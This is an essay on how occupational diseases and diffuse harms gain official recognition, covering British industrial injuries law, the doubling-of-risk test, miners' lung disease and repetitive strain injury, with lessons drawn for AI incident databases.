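# How new kinds of harm gain official recognition, and what that means for AI incident taxonomies

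## What it means for a harm to be officially recognised

A kind of harm is officially recognised when a public body decides that it counts for payment, reporting or statistics. Governments have made such decisions about harm at work for more than a century, beginning with accidents. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 covered "personal injury by accident", and Parliament added a list of industrial diseases only in 1906. The International Labour Organization (ILO), now the United Nations agency for labour standards, drew up its first international list of occupational diseases in 1925. That list had three diseases, according to the ILO's *Work-related Diseases and Occupational Diseases* (2011). Hand cramps, cancers that appear thirty years after exposure to dust, and breakdown from overwork were recognised later, where they have been recognised at all. People who collect reports of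 harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same kind of decision about which harms to count.

One claim illustrates the difficulty. Mr Faulds was a senior officer in the Strathclyde Fire Brigade in Scotland, with about 27 years' service. He attended fatal fires and road crashes and, in 1987, an air crash at Lochwinnoch, where he was ordered to photograph the mutilated bodies and take detailed notes. He later gave officials a rough list of 31 incidents and 40 deaths. The brigade discharged him on medical grounds in 1993 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and he claimed industrial injuries benefit, the British state payment to people hurt by their work. The form asked how the accident had happened. He described the scenes he had attended and added that "the trauma built up unnoticed". Further forms asked to whom he had reported each accident, and each time he answered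 that "the nature of the injury does not show till later".

In *Chief Adjudication Officer v. Faulds* (2000), nobody disputed that Faulds had a stress disorder caused by his work, but he was claiming under a statute that paid for injury caused "by accident". A tribunal, a commissioner and Scotland's Court of Session all found for him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the government's appeal by four to one. Lord Clyde, who gave the leading speech, noted that the legislation refers to "the day of the accident" and makes workers give notice of an accident as soon as practicable. He concluded that there has to be an accident distinct from the injury, and that a stress disorder that comes from a stressful job is not enough. Lord Hope thought the claim would have succeeded easily with evidence tying the disorder to the shock of one incident, or of each of a series, and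 the judges sent the case back for a commissioner to look into that. Lord Hutton dissented because he considered the encounters with horrifying sights to be accidents, which had happened on identifiable occasions.

The accident test was awkward from the start. In February 1898, before the 1897 Act came into operation, a member of Parliament asked whether it would help three girls blinded by lead poisoning in the potteries. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Attorney General replied that it would depend on whether the injury resulted from an accident. Judges later interpreted the word fairly broadly. In the early 1920s they allowed a young woman compensation for blood poisoning after months of small cuts to her hands, because each cut was an accident, even though no one could tell which had caused the poisoning. But in 1948 they refused compensation to a slate worker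 with silicosis, a scarring of the lungs by stone dust. They held that inhaling countless particles over many years was a "process" rather than an accident. The special silicosis schemes did not cover him either, because the rock he worked contained too little silica.

Even a sudden injury on a known date may not be officially recognised. James Scullion, an accountant for the Ministry of Defence, spent the first months of 2002 doing two absent colleagues' work as well as his own, and on 25 March he had a cardiac arrest in his office. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Scullion* (2010), Lord Justice Pill held that the cardiac arrest was the injury and could not also be the accident. He added that different considerations might have applied if Mr Scullion had been lifting a heavy bundle of papers at the time.

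### Payment, reporting and statistics

Official recognition of a harm can entitle a person to money, require someone to report it, or create a category in statistics, and a harm can have one of these without the others. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/2609* (2025) covers all three in its model schedule of occupational diseases for EU member states. Annex I lists diseases that states should compensate, and states should bring their statistics into line with this list. Annex II lists diseases that are only suspected of being caused by work. States should ensure that cases of these are reported and gather data on them, and the European Commission may later move these diseases to Annex I. The recommendation is not binding, and each state sets its own criteria for recognising a case.

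A disease reported under Annex II can later qualify for compensation under Annex I. Cancer of the larynx caused by asbestos was in Annex II until December 2025, when the Commission moved it to Annex I. The Commission then added cancers of the colon, rectum and stomach caused by asbestos to Annex II, whose suspected occupational diseases include tooth decay in chocolate workers and nodules on the vocal cords. Neither annex contains a mental disorder. The Commission names work-related psychosocial disorders only where it asks states to promote research, though two broader requests could cover them. It asks states to give workers a right to compensation for any unlisted disease that can be proved occupational, and to collect data on any disease of an occupational nature.

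Statistics often follow the rules for payment, even though they look like the most neutral of the three functions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1338/2008* (2008) defines a case of occupational disease as one that the national authorities have recognised. A country with a strict list of recognised diseases will therefore report little occupational disease, however much work-related illness its workers have. European figures on other work-related ill health, including psychosocial problems, come from population surveys.

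Even a well-known disease on a well-established list can be undercounted, meaning that records show less harm than occurred. The Government of Ontario's *Presumptive lists*, a review of how different countries compensate people for cancer, cites research from British Columbia on mesothelioma, a cancer closely tied to asbestos. Fewer than half of the mesothelioma patients in the province's cancer registry had ever filed a compensation claim. From late 2004, researchers and officials wrote to the doctors of newly diagnosed patients. Compensation rates rose by 10% among patients whose doctors got a letter, but the effect faded after 2006. Families called the claims process complicated and uncertain, and doctors said they did not know the system.

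### Routes to payment

A worker who has a disease but has not had an accident has up to three routes to payment, depending on the country. The easiest is a compensation list, a legal schedule of diseases, usually paired with the jobs or exposures that cause them. Britain calls a disease on its list a prescribed disease. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Entitlement to benefit and medical assessment within the IIDB scheme* (2018) explains that officials ask whether the claimant has the disease as the schedule defines it, whether they did the listed work or had the listed exposure, and whether the work caused the disease. The claimant usually has to establish only the diagnosis and the work history, because officials then presume that the work caused the disease unless someone shows otherwise. A further assessment of how disabled the claimant is determines the amount.

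The council, which advises the British government on the list, defends presumption as both kinder and cheaper. Sick people don't have to gather slow and expensive evidence, and more of the fund goes to claimants than if their cases were contested. Driscoll (2015), in *Deemed Diseases in Australia*, argues on scientific grounds that there is little point in making each worker prove that an exposure causes a disease when the evidence for this is already strong. The worker still has to show enough exposure, and officials can still rebut the presumption, although some Canadian provinces have a few presumptions that cannot be rebutted.

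The outcome then depends on what the list includes. Driscoll reports that Australian workers seldom used their lists, probably because most states had not revised them in decades. Many of the lists were based on an ILO list from 1934.

An open item is a clause that extends a list of occupational diseases to ones it doesn't name, when a link to work is shown. The ILO's 2010 list names twenty carcinogens, then adds cancers from other agents at work if a direct link between the exposure and the worker's cancer is established scientifically or by a method suited to national practice. A worker who claims under an open item doesn't get the presumption that work caused the disease, and has to provide evidence that would otherwise have been weighed before the disease was listed.

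With individual proof, claimants do not rely on a list but show that work caused their own illness. In France, a regional committee decides such cases one at a time. According to the ILO, schemes that rely wholly on a general definition of occupational disease cover every such disease in theory, but leave victims to prove that their illness is occupational, which is frequently very difficult if not impossible. Many ILO member states have favoured a mixed system, with a list for the clear cases and individual proof for the rest. Britain did not offer Mr Faulds this option, and because PTSD was not a prescribed disease, he had to base his claim on an accident.

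### Why some harms fit none of the routes

Three kinds of harm are hard to recognise through any of these routes. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, many small events or a long time, so no single event shows it. Latent disease appears years or decades after the exposure that caused it. Psychological harm is harm to a person's mental health or functioning, from distress to diagnosable illness. The categories overlap, as Mr Faulds's case shows, and the lack of a single event is only part of what makes these harms hard to recognise.

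Most illnesses also have several possible causes. The ILO separates classical occupational diseases, which generally have one causal agent and are fairly easy to identify, from work-related diseases, in which work is one factor among others. Lists suit classical occupational diseases, but with work-related diseases a doctor often cannot tell from examining a patient whether work caused the illness, and has to rely on comparing groups. The usual measure is relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among people exposed to the possible cause divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people.

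Suppose 10,000 workers breathe a certain dust and 10,000 otherwise similar workers do not. Over twenty years, 30 of the dust workers and 10 of the others develop a lung disease, so the relative risk is 3. About 10 of the 30 would presumably have fallen ill without the dust, though no examination can show which ones. The dust accounts for the other 20, so the chance that it caused the illness of any one of the 30, knowing nothing else about that person, is two in three. If only 20 dust workers had fallen ill, the relative risk would be 2 and the chance one half, which is the arithmetic behind Britain's doubling-of-risk test. Driscoll thinks it simplistic to admit only diseases with a relative risk of two or more, since real studies group together workers with very different exposures. The calculation also requires somebody to have counted the cases in both groups, which is unlikely for a harm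 that has no category yet.

People also tend to reason badly about multiple causes. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council warns officials not to rule out a claimant's job as a cause just because the claimant has bad habits or a family history of the disease. Usually the job and these other factors both contributed. Mr Scullion had mild coronary artery disease and had also been under heavy pressure at work, and his cardiologist thought the pressure may have contributed.

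Delay makes a harm harder to get recognised, both because the rules may not allow for it and because evidence gets lost. British officials generally used to presume that work had caused a disease only if it developed in the job or within a month of leaving it. That made sense in the mid-twentieth century, when most listed diseases came on quickly, but very little sense for asbestos cancers, whose first signs may take thirty years or longer to appear. After a review by the council, the government extended the period for 27 of the 71 prescribed diseases. Lost records are harder to fix than rules. When officials checked Mr Faulds's list of incidents in 1994, the brigade could not confirm the two earliest because its files did not go back that far.

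Driscoll's criteria for a list include clear diagnostic criteria, so that there is little question whether the claimant has the disease. This is reasonable when the cause will be presumed, but it excludes suffering that has no settled name and the early years of suffering that later gets one. Mr Faulds's own doctor diagnosed traumatic stress disorder in September 1990, and the psychologist who saw him the following summer judged that the symptoms had been developing for several years.

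### AI incidents, and the limit of the comparison

An AI incident database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors need a case definition, the written conditions a report must meet to be counted, and a harm taxonomy, the categories into which they sort the reports they accept. The word "event" limits what counts, much as "accident" did in the 1992 statute under which Mr Faulds claimed. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the editors have a date, a place and a victim. If someone leans on a chatbot for a year, sleeps less, stops seeing friends and ends up ill, there is no date or place to record, and perhaps no diagnosis. A hiring program that turns away slightly too many applicants from one group does harm that no single rejection letter would reveal.

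The comparison has a serious limit, however, because a compensation list determines who is paid, while an incident database only records incidents. Lord Clyde worried about opening industrial injuries benefit to every stress-related disorder caused by work, which is a concern about money. A mistaken database entry may embarrass a company, but it does not commit a public fund to paying someone for life, so a database need not require the same proof.

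American workplace law already separates recording a harm from assigning fault or awarding compensation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2001) requires most employers with more than ten staff, outside certain exempt industries, to log injuries and illnesses, and it states that an entry does not mean that anyone was at fault or that the worker is eligible for compensation. Guidance from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, confirms that a case can be recordable without being compensable, and vice versa. Something in the work environment need only have contributed to the condition, and employers must presume that it did when the event or exposure happened there. The case must also be serious enough, so a skin rash is logged only if it leads to, say, days off work or treatment beyond first aid.

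Mental illness is on the list of exceptions, along with the common cold and injuries from personal grooming. An employer need not log it as work-related unless the employee volunteers an opinion from a doctor or other qualified professional that the employee has a mental illness and that it is work-related. Nobody is paid based on this log, yet the rules require more proof for mental illness than for physical injury.

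## Britain's list of industrial diseases and the doubling-of-risk test

When Parliament first listed industrial diseases, in 1906, it chose six that people rarely got outside work. They were anthrax, poisoning by lead, mercury, phosphorus or arsenic, and ancylostomiasis, a hookworm infection found among miners. The schedule tied each disease to particular work processes. The Act also let the Home Secretary add diseases but gave no criteria for choosing them. According to the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Our History*, that task fell to the Samuel Committee. The committee looked for illnesses that kept people off work for more than a week and were so specific to a job that a claimant could establish the cause in each case, and it recommended eighteen. Telegraphists' cramp was an early addition, and by 1948 the list had grown to 41 diseases.

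A wool sorter with anthrax can reasonably be asked to prove that his work caused the disease, but a miner with bronchitis who also smokes cannot, because nothing in his lungs will show whether mining or smoking made him ill. The National Insurance (Industrial Injuries) Act 1946, which made the state responsible for paying, relaxed this requirement. A minister could now list a disease that was a risk of the occupation and not one common to everybody, provided that the link between job and illness in particular cases could be "established or presumed with reasonable certainty". The words "or presumed" let officials rely on evidence about groups of workers when they cannot find the cause in an individual. The Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992 keeps the test in almost the same words.

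The 1946 Act also created the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council. It usually has about 17 members, including doctors, scientists and a lawyer, with equal numbers of employers' and workers' representatives. It plays no part in individual claims and has almost no money for research, so it depends on what others choose to study. Anyone can suggest a disease, and miners' unions often do. In slides published by the Scottish Parliament, Lesley Rushton, who chaired the council until March 2025, explained that after the council makes a recommendation, officials estimate the number of claims and the cost, ministers decide, and draft regulations go back to the council and then to Parliament.

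Listing a disease can take years after the council recommends it. In May 2014 the council recommended listing Dupuytren's contracture, which bends the fingers permanently into the palm, for people who had used vibrating tools for ten years or more. In July 2019 the regulations had still not come into force.

### Why the risk has to double

The statute requires reasonable certainty and does not mention doubling. The council takes reasonable certainty to mean "more likely than not", the ordinary standard of proof in civil courts. Some diseases can meet that standard without statistics. Coal workers' pneumoconiosis, the scarring that coal dust leaves in the lungs, has no other cause. A baker's asthma can be attributed to work if it improves on holiday, returns at work and proves to be an allergy to something found only in the bakery. Cases of lung cancer and arthritis of the knee have no such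 features linking them to work.

For these, the council uses relative risk, and the calculation for the 10,000 dust workers can be written as a formula. If R0 is the risk without the exposure, R1 is the risk with it, and RR is the ratio R1/R0, then the excess cases make up (R1 − R0)/R1, or (RR − 1)/RR, of all cases in the exposed group. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction, and it is one half when RR = 2. The council treats it as the probability that work caused any one exposed worker's illness, so "more likely than not" means a relative risk above 2.

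The council's *Deciding which diseases should be covered by Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefit (IIDB)*, a 2015 guide for the public, uses the example of a disease that 10 in every 1,000 people develop anyway. The table applies the formula to that background risk.

| Cases per 1,000 exposed workers | Relative risk | Excess cases | Excess fraction | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 2 | 1/6 | No |
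| 15 | 1.5 | 5 | 1/3 | No |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 1/2 | No, exactly even |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | 2/3 | Yes, if the studies are good |

At 15 cases per 1,000, five of the 15 sick workers are excess cases, people who would have stayed well in another job. The scheme pays none of the 15, because nobody can tell which five they are. At 21 cases per 1,000 it would pay all 21, including the ten who would presumably have fallen ill anyway. Keith Palmer, then the council's chair, acknowledged this effect of crossing the threshold at a public meeting in Edinburgh, according to the council's *Proceedings of the 13th Public Meeting* (2014). Once a disease is on the list, every exposed worker who has it benefits in principle from the presumption.

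The test does not depend on how many people are exposed. Suppose the background rate of a disease is 10 cases per 1,000 people, and 100,000 people do a job with 15 cases per 1,000 while 1,000 people do a job with 30. The first job produces 500 excess cases and no payments, and the second produces 20 excess cases and 30 payments. The council acknowledges this in its guide, using the example of shift work and heart disease. Some studies suggest that shift work raises the risk of heart disease by 20%, and others do not. If it does, the number of avoidable cases could be large, because shift work and heart disease are both common, and the council accepts that this would raise important questions about prevention. But only one in six cases among shift workers would be due to the shifts, so none would qualify for benefit.

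### The test in use

A single study with a relative risk above 2 is not usually enough. The council wants several good independent studies that agree, a disease that doctors can diagnose reliably, and an exposure that a benefits official can check. For example, farmers were overrepresented on waiting lists for hip surgery, but this was weak evidence that farming causes arthritis of the hip, because people who need sound hips for their work may seek treatment sooner. Researchers in Southampton and Sweden avoided this problem by using X-rays that showed the hips but had been taken for other reasons, such as kidney disease. They found that farmers had between two and ten times the usual risk. The council recommended listing the disease for anyone with at least ten years of farm work.

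Other groups have been turned down even though studies found a raised risk. According to its *Annual Report 2011/2012*, the council recommended listing lung cancer for coke oven workers, whose risk appeared to have more than doubled. In the same year it turned down foundry workers, whose risk was higher than normal but well short of double. By 2014 it had also found four new studies of breast cancer in shift workers, with relative risks of 1.1, 1.4, 1.4 and, after more than twenty years of shifts, 2.5. At a relative risk of 1.4, two in every seven cancers among shift workers would be excess cases. The council judged the evidence insufficient, although Denmark had already put the disease on its compensation list by the time the council first looked at it.

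Vaguely defined exposures cause a separate problem. When the council reviewed Dupuytren's contracture, it found evidence of increased risk from both vibrating tools and manual work in general. It pursued only the tools, because researchers' definitions of manual work were too broad for an official to apply.

Women's occupational diseases have tended not to meet these requirements. The council's *IIAC annual report* (2025) describes a review of women's occupational health, which the council commissioned because it had never examined the subject. The researchers found many papers, but the reviews generally did not report results by gender, and the relative risks were invariably below 2. Mental health, reproductive problems, and muscle and joint disorders were areas of concern. It is hard to know how much the low relative risks reflect smaller risks and how much they reflect thinner research,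 but the evidence fails the council's test in either case.

### The objection from Greenland and Robins

The subtraction in the table is sound if the two groups are comparable. In papers from 1988 onwards, the American epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to the next step, which treats the excess fraction as the probability that exposure caused a given case.

The comparison group shows that about ten of the 20 workers per 1,000 who developed the disease would have done so without the exposure. The council concludes that the job had nothing to do with those ten illnesses. This does not follow, because the job may have brought the disease on earlier, say at fifty instead of sixty. Such a worker has lost ten healthy years to the job but adds nothing to the excess, because he would have counted as a case either way.

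Suppose a dust causes no new cases of a disease but makes every case among exposed workers occur ten years earlier. If researchers follow the exposed and unexposed groups until everyone has died, they will count the same number of cases in each. The relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, although the dust harmed every exposed worker who got the disease. Studies that compare people at the same age will detect some of this harm, but they cannot in general separate new cases from hastened ones. An exposure that causes the disease in some people and prevents it in others would also hide cases.

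The excess fraction is therefore a minimum. At a relative risk of 1.5, the job contributed to the illness of at least a third of the sick workers, and possibly all of them. Case counts can't show where in that range the true share lies without assumptions about how the disease develops.

This undermines only half of the council's reasoning. If a well-measured relative risk is above 2, work probably did contribute to a typical case, and listing the disease is justified. If it is below 2, the council's guide says that "work is no longer more likely than not to be the culprit", but the figures show only that the council cannot demonstrate that work is the more likely cause. That may be enough for a scheme that puts the burden of proof on the claimant, but it is a much weaker conclusion to give a foundry worker with lung cancer than the guide's wording suggests.

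The best argument for the rule is that officials can use it. A probability somewhere between a third and one doesn't help an official decide claims. When Andrew Watterson, an academic at the University of Stirling, raised other countries' practice at the Edinburgh meeting, the council replied that some schemes pay for any accepted excess risk, with larger awards for larger risks, and that others ask experts to judge each case. It doubted that experts could do this on scientific grounds when the occupational cases look exactly like the rest. Palmer added that 95% of the British scheme's costs went to claimants, compared with 60% in civil litigation, and that claims took months while lawsuits took years.

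These are good reasons to have a fixed rule, but they don't show that the rule should be all or nothing. A sliding scale can be just as mechanical. If each of the fifteen workers in the table received a third of the full payment, the total would equal full payment for the five excess cases, and no official would have to decide who the five were. The awards would be small, some people would get money for illnesses that work did not cause, and Parliament might well have to change the words "reasonable certainty". But the council's present rule also pays some people whose work did not cause their illness, as long as the risk is more than doubled.

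British courts do not always insist on doubling either. At a 2019 meeting in Leeds, council member Keith Corkan described the Bonnington test, named after a 1956 case about a steelworker's dust disease (*16th IIAC public meeting*). Where two agents together cause an illness, a person suing an employer for negligence can succeed by showing that the employer's share made a material contribution. Coal miners had won damages for lung disease, and so had the family of a dead coke oven worker with chronic bronchitis, whose employer admitted causing the disease. Coke oven workers could not, however, claim industrial injuries benefit for chronic bronchitis.

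### Miners' lungs

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is the current name for a group of conditions that includes chronic bronchitis and emphysema. It narrows the airways and destroys the air sacs. About 1.2 million people in the UK have it, and smoking is the main cause. Most mid-twentieth-century miners breathed coal dust and many also smoked, which makes the disease a particularly hard case for the council's test.

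Anthony Seaton, a chest physician on the council, recounted the history at the Edinburgh meeting. In the 1930s doctors found that miners with pneumoconiosis commonly had emphysema as well, and some suggested that coal dust was responsible. From the 1950s to the 1990s they argued over whether the cause was dust, smoking or both. Most believed that dust caused COPD only in miners who also had progressive massive fibrosis, the severe form of pneumoconiosis, and that smoking caused it in all the others.

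A study of 50,000 miners by the Institute of Occupational Medicine in Edinburgh contradicted this view. Miners who had breathed more dust had worse lung function, more emphysema and a higher risk of dying from bronchitis or emphysema, and the pattern held across age groups. The council reviewed the evidence in 1988 and did not recommend listing the disease. By then there were good grounds to think that dust damaged miners' lungs, but not that it more than doubled the risk.

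Part of the solution was to look at severe disease. Doctors measure COPD by the volume of air a person can blow out in one second. Researchers found that miners heavily exposed to dust were twice as likely as lightly exposed miners to manage less than 65% of the expected volume, among both smokers and non-smokers. In 1992, after new research had come out, the council recommended listing chronic bronchitis and emphysema for miners who had lost a litre of that volume, had worked underground for at least twenty years and had signs of pneumoconiosis on an X-ray. Seaton described the one-litre loss as the level at which coal dust is more likely than not to be involved. This narrower definition in effect met the test, but it excluded miners with milder damage.

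It later widened the entry. In 1996 it recommended dropping the X-ray requirement, which had excluded miners whose dust-damaged lungs lacked the typical marks. In 2007 it added workers who screened coal at the surface, after somebody raised their case at a public meeting. It also considered other trades, such as welding, but found the evidence too weak.

The council has called the entry for miners "rough and ready". Alan Cummings of the Durham Miners' Association told the Edinburgh meeting about non-smokers whom officials had refused because they had worked underground for only 19 years and 265 days. A union representative asked for a shorter qualifying period at the dustiest pits. The council answered that old Coal Board records might in theory allow this for some miners, but that nobody could do it for every claimant and there had to be a cut-off somewhere. Officials do not consider whether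 a miner smoked, because the research behind the entry covered both smokers and non-smokers.

There is a good argument for ignoring smoking, which Neil Pearce, an epidemiologist on the council, explained with made-up figures for lung cancer and asbestos. Among non-smokers, 1 person in 1,000 gets the disease without asbestos exposure and 4 in 1,000 get it with exposure. Among smokers, the figures are 9 and 36 in 1,000. Asbestos multiplies the risk by four in both groups, so the excess fraction is 75% in both. Smoking makes the disease far more likely without making asbestos any less likely to have contributed.

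Pearce then split up the 36 cases among smokers with asbestos exposure. One came from background causes, 8 from smoking without asbestos, 3 from asbestos without smoking, and 24 from the two together. Preventing smoking would have avoided 32 of the cases, or 89%, and preventing asbestos exposure would have avoided 27, or 75%. These add up to more than 100% because 24 cases needed both causes. A doctor who subtracts 89 from 100 and decides that asbestos can account for at most 11% has made an arithmetical mistake, and Pearce suggested that it is a common one. In New Zealand the authorities were hearing of 30 to 40 occupational cancers a year when researchers expected about 300. If the patient smoked, the family doctor usually looked no further. (Pearce's split also assumes that asbestos played no part in the 9 background and smoking-only cases, which is the assumption that Greenland and Robins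 reject.)

COPD is still not on the list for workers outside the coal industry. The council's 2025 report mentions consistent links between the disease and construction, tunnelling, foundries, cotton, grain, welding and farming. At the Leeds meeting Chris Stenton, another council member, explained that good measurements are scarce because people in work start with better lungs than average, those whom the job makes ill tend to leave it, and few employers kept records of dust. He also reported that people exposed to mining, welding, factory work, asbestos or other dusty work had a 35% higher chance of a COPD diagnosis. If that is taken as a relative risk of 1.35, about a quarter of the cases in these workers are excess cases. Some of these jobs may well carry a doubled risk, but researchers would need to study them separately to find out which.

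### The test and the list in 2025 and 2026

The council began to reconsider the doubling rule in 2025. Its new chair, Gillian Leng, wanted a single guide to how the council makes decisions, and the draft led members to discuss what they meant by reasonable certainty. The council's *Minutes of the hybrid meeting* (2025) for October record the point that doubling is the council's own rule, which it could loosen without a change in legislation. One member thought the council had at times demanded something closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt, while another considered its reading of the law liberal. Members also noted that courts increasingly rely on material risk, though some doubted the council should follow them.

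In January 2026, according to the council's *Minutes of the hybrid meeting* (2026), a member said that the council may go ahead without a doubled risk and that the draft failed to make this clear. Rushton had made a similar point in slides. Where studies are few, the council gathers the available evidence on exposure, risk and illness, and judges whether work is more likely than not the cause. At the same meeting, Leng wanted members to consider routinely how an exposure might cause a disease. One member warned that if this became a condition, the council could dismiss strong associations because nobody yet understood the mechanism.

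The guide was still unfinished in April, when the council's *IIAC Meeting Minutes of the Hybrid meeting* (2026) described the proposed changes to how it works as "an evolution rather than a revolution". Members agreed at that meeting to look into a new Dutch scheme that pays a lump sum when the link between a workplace substance and a disease is plausible enough, and that takes account of uncertainty about how risk rises with exposure. Scotland may move sooner, because its government is now responsible for the benefit. The Scottish Government's *Employment Injury Assistance Steering Group minutes* (2026) report that in December 2025 an advisory group met Leng and afterwards discussed an alternative to the doubling-of-risk test and a Scottish body to replace the council.

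The list has changed more slowly than the discussion about it. Ministers sent the council no draft regulations in the year to March 2025. In 2022 the council recommended listing five serious complications of COVID-19 for health and social care workers, and in November 2024 it recommended the same for transport workers who deal with the public. There was little direct evidence about infections among drivers, so the council relied on death certificates that mentioned COVID-19 and concluded that the risk of infection had probably more than doubled. The minister for social security, Stephen Timms, replied with concerns about parts of both reports. In January 2026 officials were still assessing the recommendations.

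At that January meeting the council chose lung cancer from chromium as its next subject to study in full, because some groups of workers appeared to have at least double the usual risk. It also asked for a preliminary paper on post-traumatic stress disorder in prison officers. Members had first considered emergency workers. Some of those workers had claimed for the disorder as an accident, as Mr Faulds did, and officials had accepted claims made that way. Before going further, the council and the department planned workshops on the difference between an accident and a disease.

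## Repetitive strain injury in Britain, Australia and the United States

The six diseases on Britain's first schedule all came from a poison or an infection. In 1908 Britain added telegraphists' cramp, which came from tapping a Morse key. *Glassworker's and Telegraphist's Diseases* (1908), an item in the medical weekly The Hospital, lists its main features as spasm, tremor and weakness, along with pain that could spread well beyond the muscles that worked the key. The disease first appeared in Post Office reports in 1875. Haward's thesis on its history, *Telegraphists' cramp* (2019), calls it the first office-based occupational disease and attributes its later prominence largely to politics, as the growing Post Office unions were challenging pay and working conditions.

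A government committee recommended the listing in a supplementary report, which reached Parliament on 6 November 1908, according to Hansard (1908). The Home Secretary's order extending the schedule is dated 2 December. The Hansard entry does not list the diseases he added, but The Hospital had reported four days before the order that the cramp was about to qualify.

The Hospital gave no figures for the cramp. It relied on doctors' familiarity with the disease, saying that anyone with experience of Post Office work would admit it was a fairly definite condition, although with a "strong neurasthenic element", meaning nervous exhaustion. The evidence was much better for the committee's other subject, cataract in glassworkers. A medical inspector of factories had examined nearly 800 workers and found clouded lenses five times as common among furnace workers in their thirties as among other workers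 of that age. Yet the committee wanted to compensate only glassworkers who had an operation, and for six months at most, partly because a man could work for years at full wages after the clouding began.

Telegraphists had an advantage unrelated to the strength of the evidence, because their disease was named after their job. By definition nobody else could have it, so it needed no comparison group. Clerks got a similar cramp from holding a pen, but a committee did not report on whether to list theirs until 1913 (Hansard, 1913).

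### Reporting the cramp

Telegraphists took a risk by admitting to cramp, even after it became compensable. *The Hospital* predicted that listing the disease might keep people with a history of nervous illness from getting jobs in telegraphy. In December 1908 the Post Office promised to tell sufferers what procedure to follow, but it had still not done so the following May, according to Hansard's *Telegraph cramp*. A member of Parliament then complained that the Post Office had withheld a Liverpool telegraphist's pay increment because of cramp and had not let him make a statement (Hansard, 1909). Another asked about Jane Shaw, who had left the Manchester office in 1908 after a nervous breakdown and cramp. He said that two outside doctors had contradicted the Post Office's doctor, and that the Post Office now refused to take her back.

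In 1912, J. R. Clynes asked in Parliament why managers in Manchester had moved Bradley, a telegraphist known to have cramp, to a rota with much more time at the instrument, allegedly so that they could observe him (Hansard, 1912). Two years later, the Postmaster-General conceded that some sufferers had not received a pay rise given to other telegraphists. The member questioning him pointed out that a parliamentary committee had advised moving sufferers to other duties on the same pay scale (Hansard, 1914). These are mostly allegations by members speaking for constituents, but they suggest that the official count of cramp left some sufferers out.

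The number of known cases still grew. An undated history of the medical theories, also called *Telegraphists' Cramp*, describes the disease as increasingly prevalent in the first decade of the century. In April 1910 the Postmaster-General, Herbert Samuel, who had earlier led the committee that chose diseases for the schedule, appointed another committee to study the cramp and its prevention. The Hospital's *News and Events of the Week* (1910) lists Harold Thompson, a London physician, and J. Sinclair, a Post Office medical officer, among the members. The Departmental Committee on Telegraphists Cramp (1911) published a 75-page report. In 1912 Thompson and Sinclair attributed the cramp to a breakdown in some controlling mechanism in the brain. They thought it happened when repeated muscle fatigue affected someone with an underlying psychological instability.

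That theory might explain why some telegraphists got the cramp and others didn't. It cannot easily explain why there were more cases in 1910 than in 1900, unless telegraphists had become more unstable or their work more tiring. Listing might explain part of the increase. Telegraphists could not claim for the cramp before December 1908, so claims had to rise from zero even if nobody's hand got worse. But listing cannot explain any increase before then.

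### The Australian epidemic

Telecom Australia, the state-owned telephone company, began moving its directory assistance operators from paper lists to computer terminals in 1982. The next year some of them reported pain in the fingers, wrists, forearms, neck or shoulders. Their union blamed the keyboards, and the condition became known as repetition strain injury, or RSI. By February 1985 the union put the number of cases at about 1,200, more than seven times the figure eight months earlier.

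Bruce Hocking, Telecom's director of occupational health, later counted 3,976 reports across the company in the first half of the decade, 83% of them from women. Telephonists made 1,886 of the reports, a rate of 343 for every 1,000 keyboard staff, compared with 284 among clerks, 116 among process workers and 34 among telegraphists, who typed much faster than the telephonists. The trouble lasted more than 26 weeks for 644 people. Telecom spent over 15 million Australian dollars on treatment, rehabilitation, compensation and redundancies.

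Claims peaked nationally in 1985 and then slowly fell. The Canberra Times ran one article about RSI in 1982, 31 in 1984, 47 in 1985, 54 in 1986 and 11 in 1989. Coverage rose in 1986 while claims fell, which suggests that newspapers were not the main cause of the epidemic, although some of the later articles may have been sceptical.

Arm pain was present in Australian workplaces more than a decade before the epidemic. *An Australian study of telegraphists' cramp* (Ferguson, 1971) reports interviews with 516 telegraphists in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, 93% of those available. Seventy-three of them (14%) had occupational cramp, about four times the rate at which Telecom's telegraphists reported RSI during the epidemic. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Ferguson asked everyone and Telecom counted only those who came forward. The gap between them suggests that a great deal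 of arm trouble never reaches an employer's records.

### Injury, neurosis or label

Doctors disagreed about what the operators had. Bammer and Martin (1988), two Australian academics, reviewed the papers both sides had published up to January of that year. On what they call the standard view, work injures the neck, shoulders and arms through rapid repetition, less frequent but forceful movements, or holding one position for a long time. Some of the resulting conditions had a well-understood physical basis, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist. But Ferguson thought most cases were diffuse muscle pain, which nobody had linked to any particular damage. X-rays and nerve tests usually found nothing, and doctors diagnosed it from the patient's account, from tenderness, and from pain when the patient moved a joint or tensed a muscle.

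Critics offered four other explanations. A few hinted that claimants were faking. Some diagnosed compensation neurosis, an unconscious wish for money or attention that prolongs a real injury. Yolande Lucire diagnosed conversion disorder, in which emotional conflict turns into pain without any injury, and considered the epidemic a form of mass hysteria. The American rheumatologist Nortin Hadler thought most sufferers had ordinary fatigue, which people elsewhere put up with but Australians had learned to report.

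Bammer and Martin concluded that these explanations had even more problems than the standard view. The critics demanded objective signs of injury but published no criteria for diagnosing neurosis. The only relevant study Bammer and Martin knew of found that people with RSI scored no higher than a control group on a test of neuroticism. Nobody had shown that treatment based on the psychological theories worked. One surgeon had written that he saw the condition almost only in people making compensation claims. This is weak evidence, because a surgeon whom insurers and lawyers consult will see mostly claimants, and another doctor, Hunter Fry, had found similar disorders in musicians. Bammer and Martin suspected that each explanation was right for only some patients.

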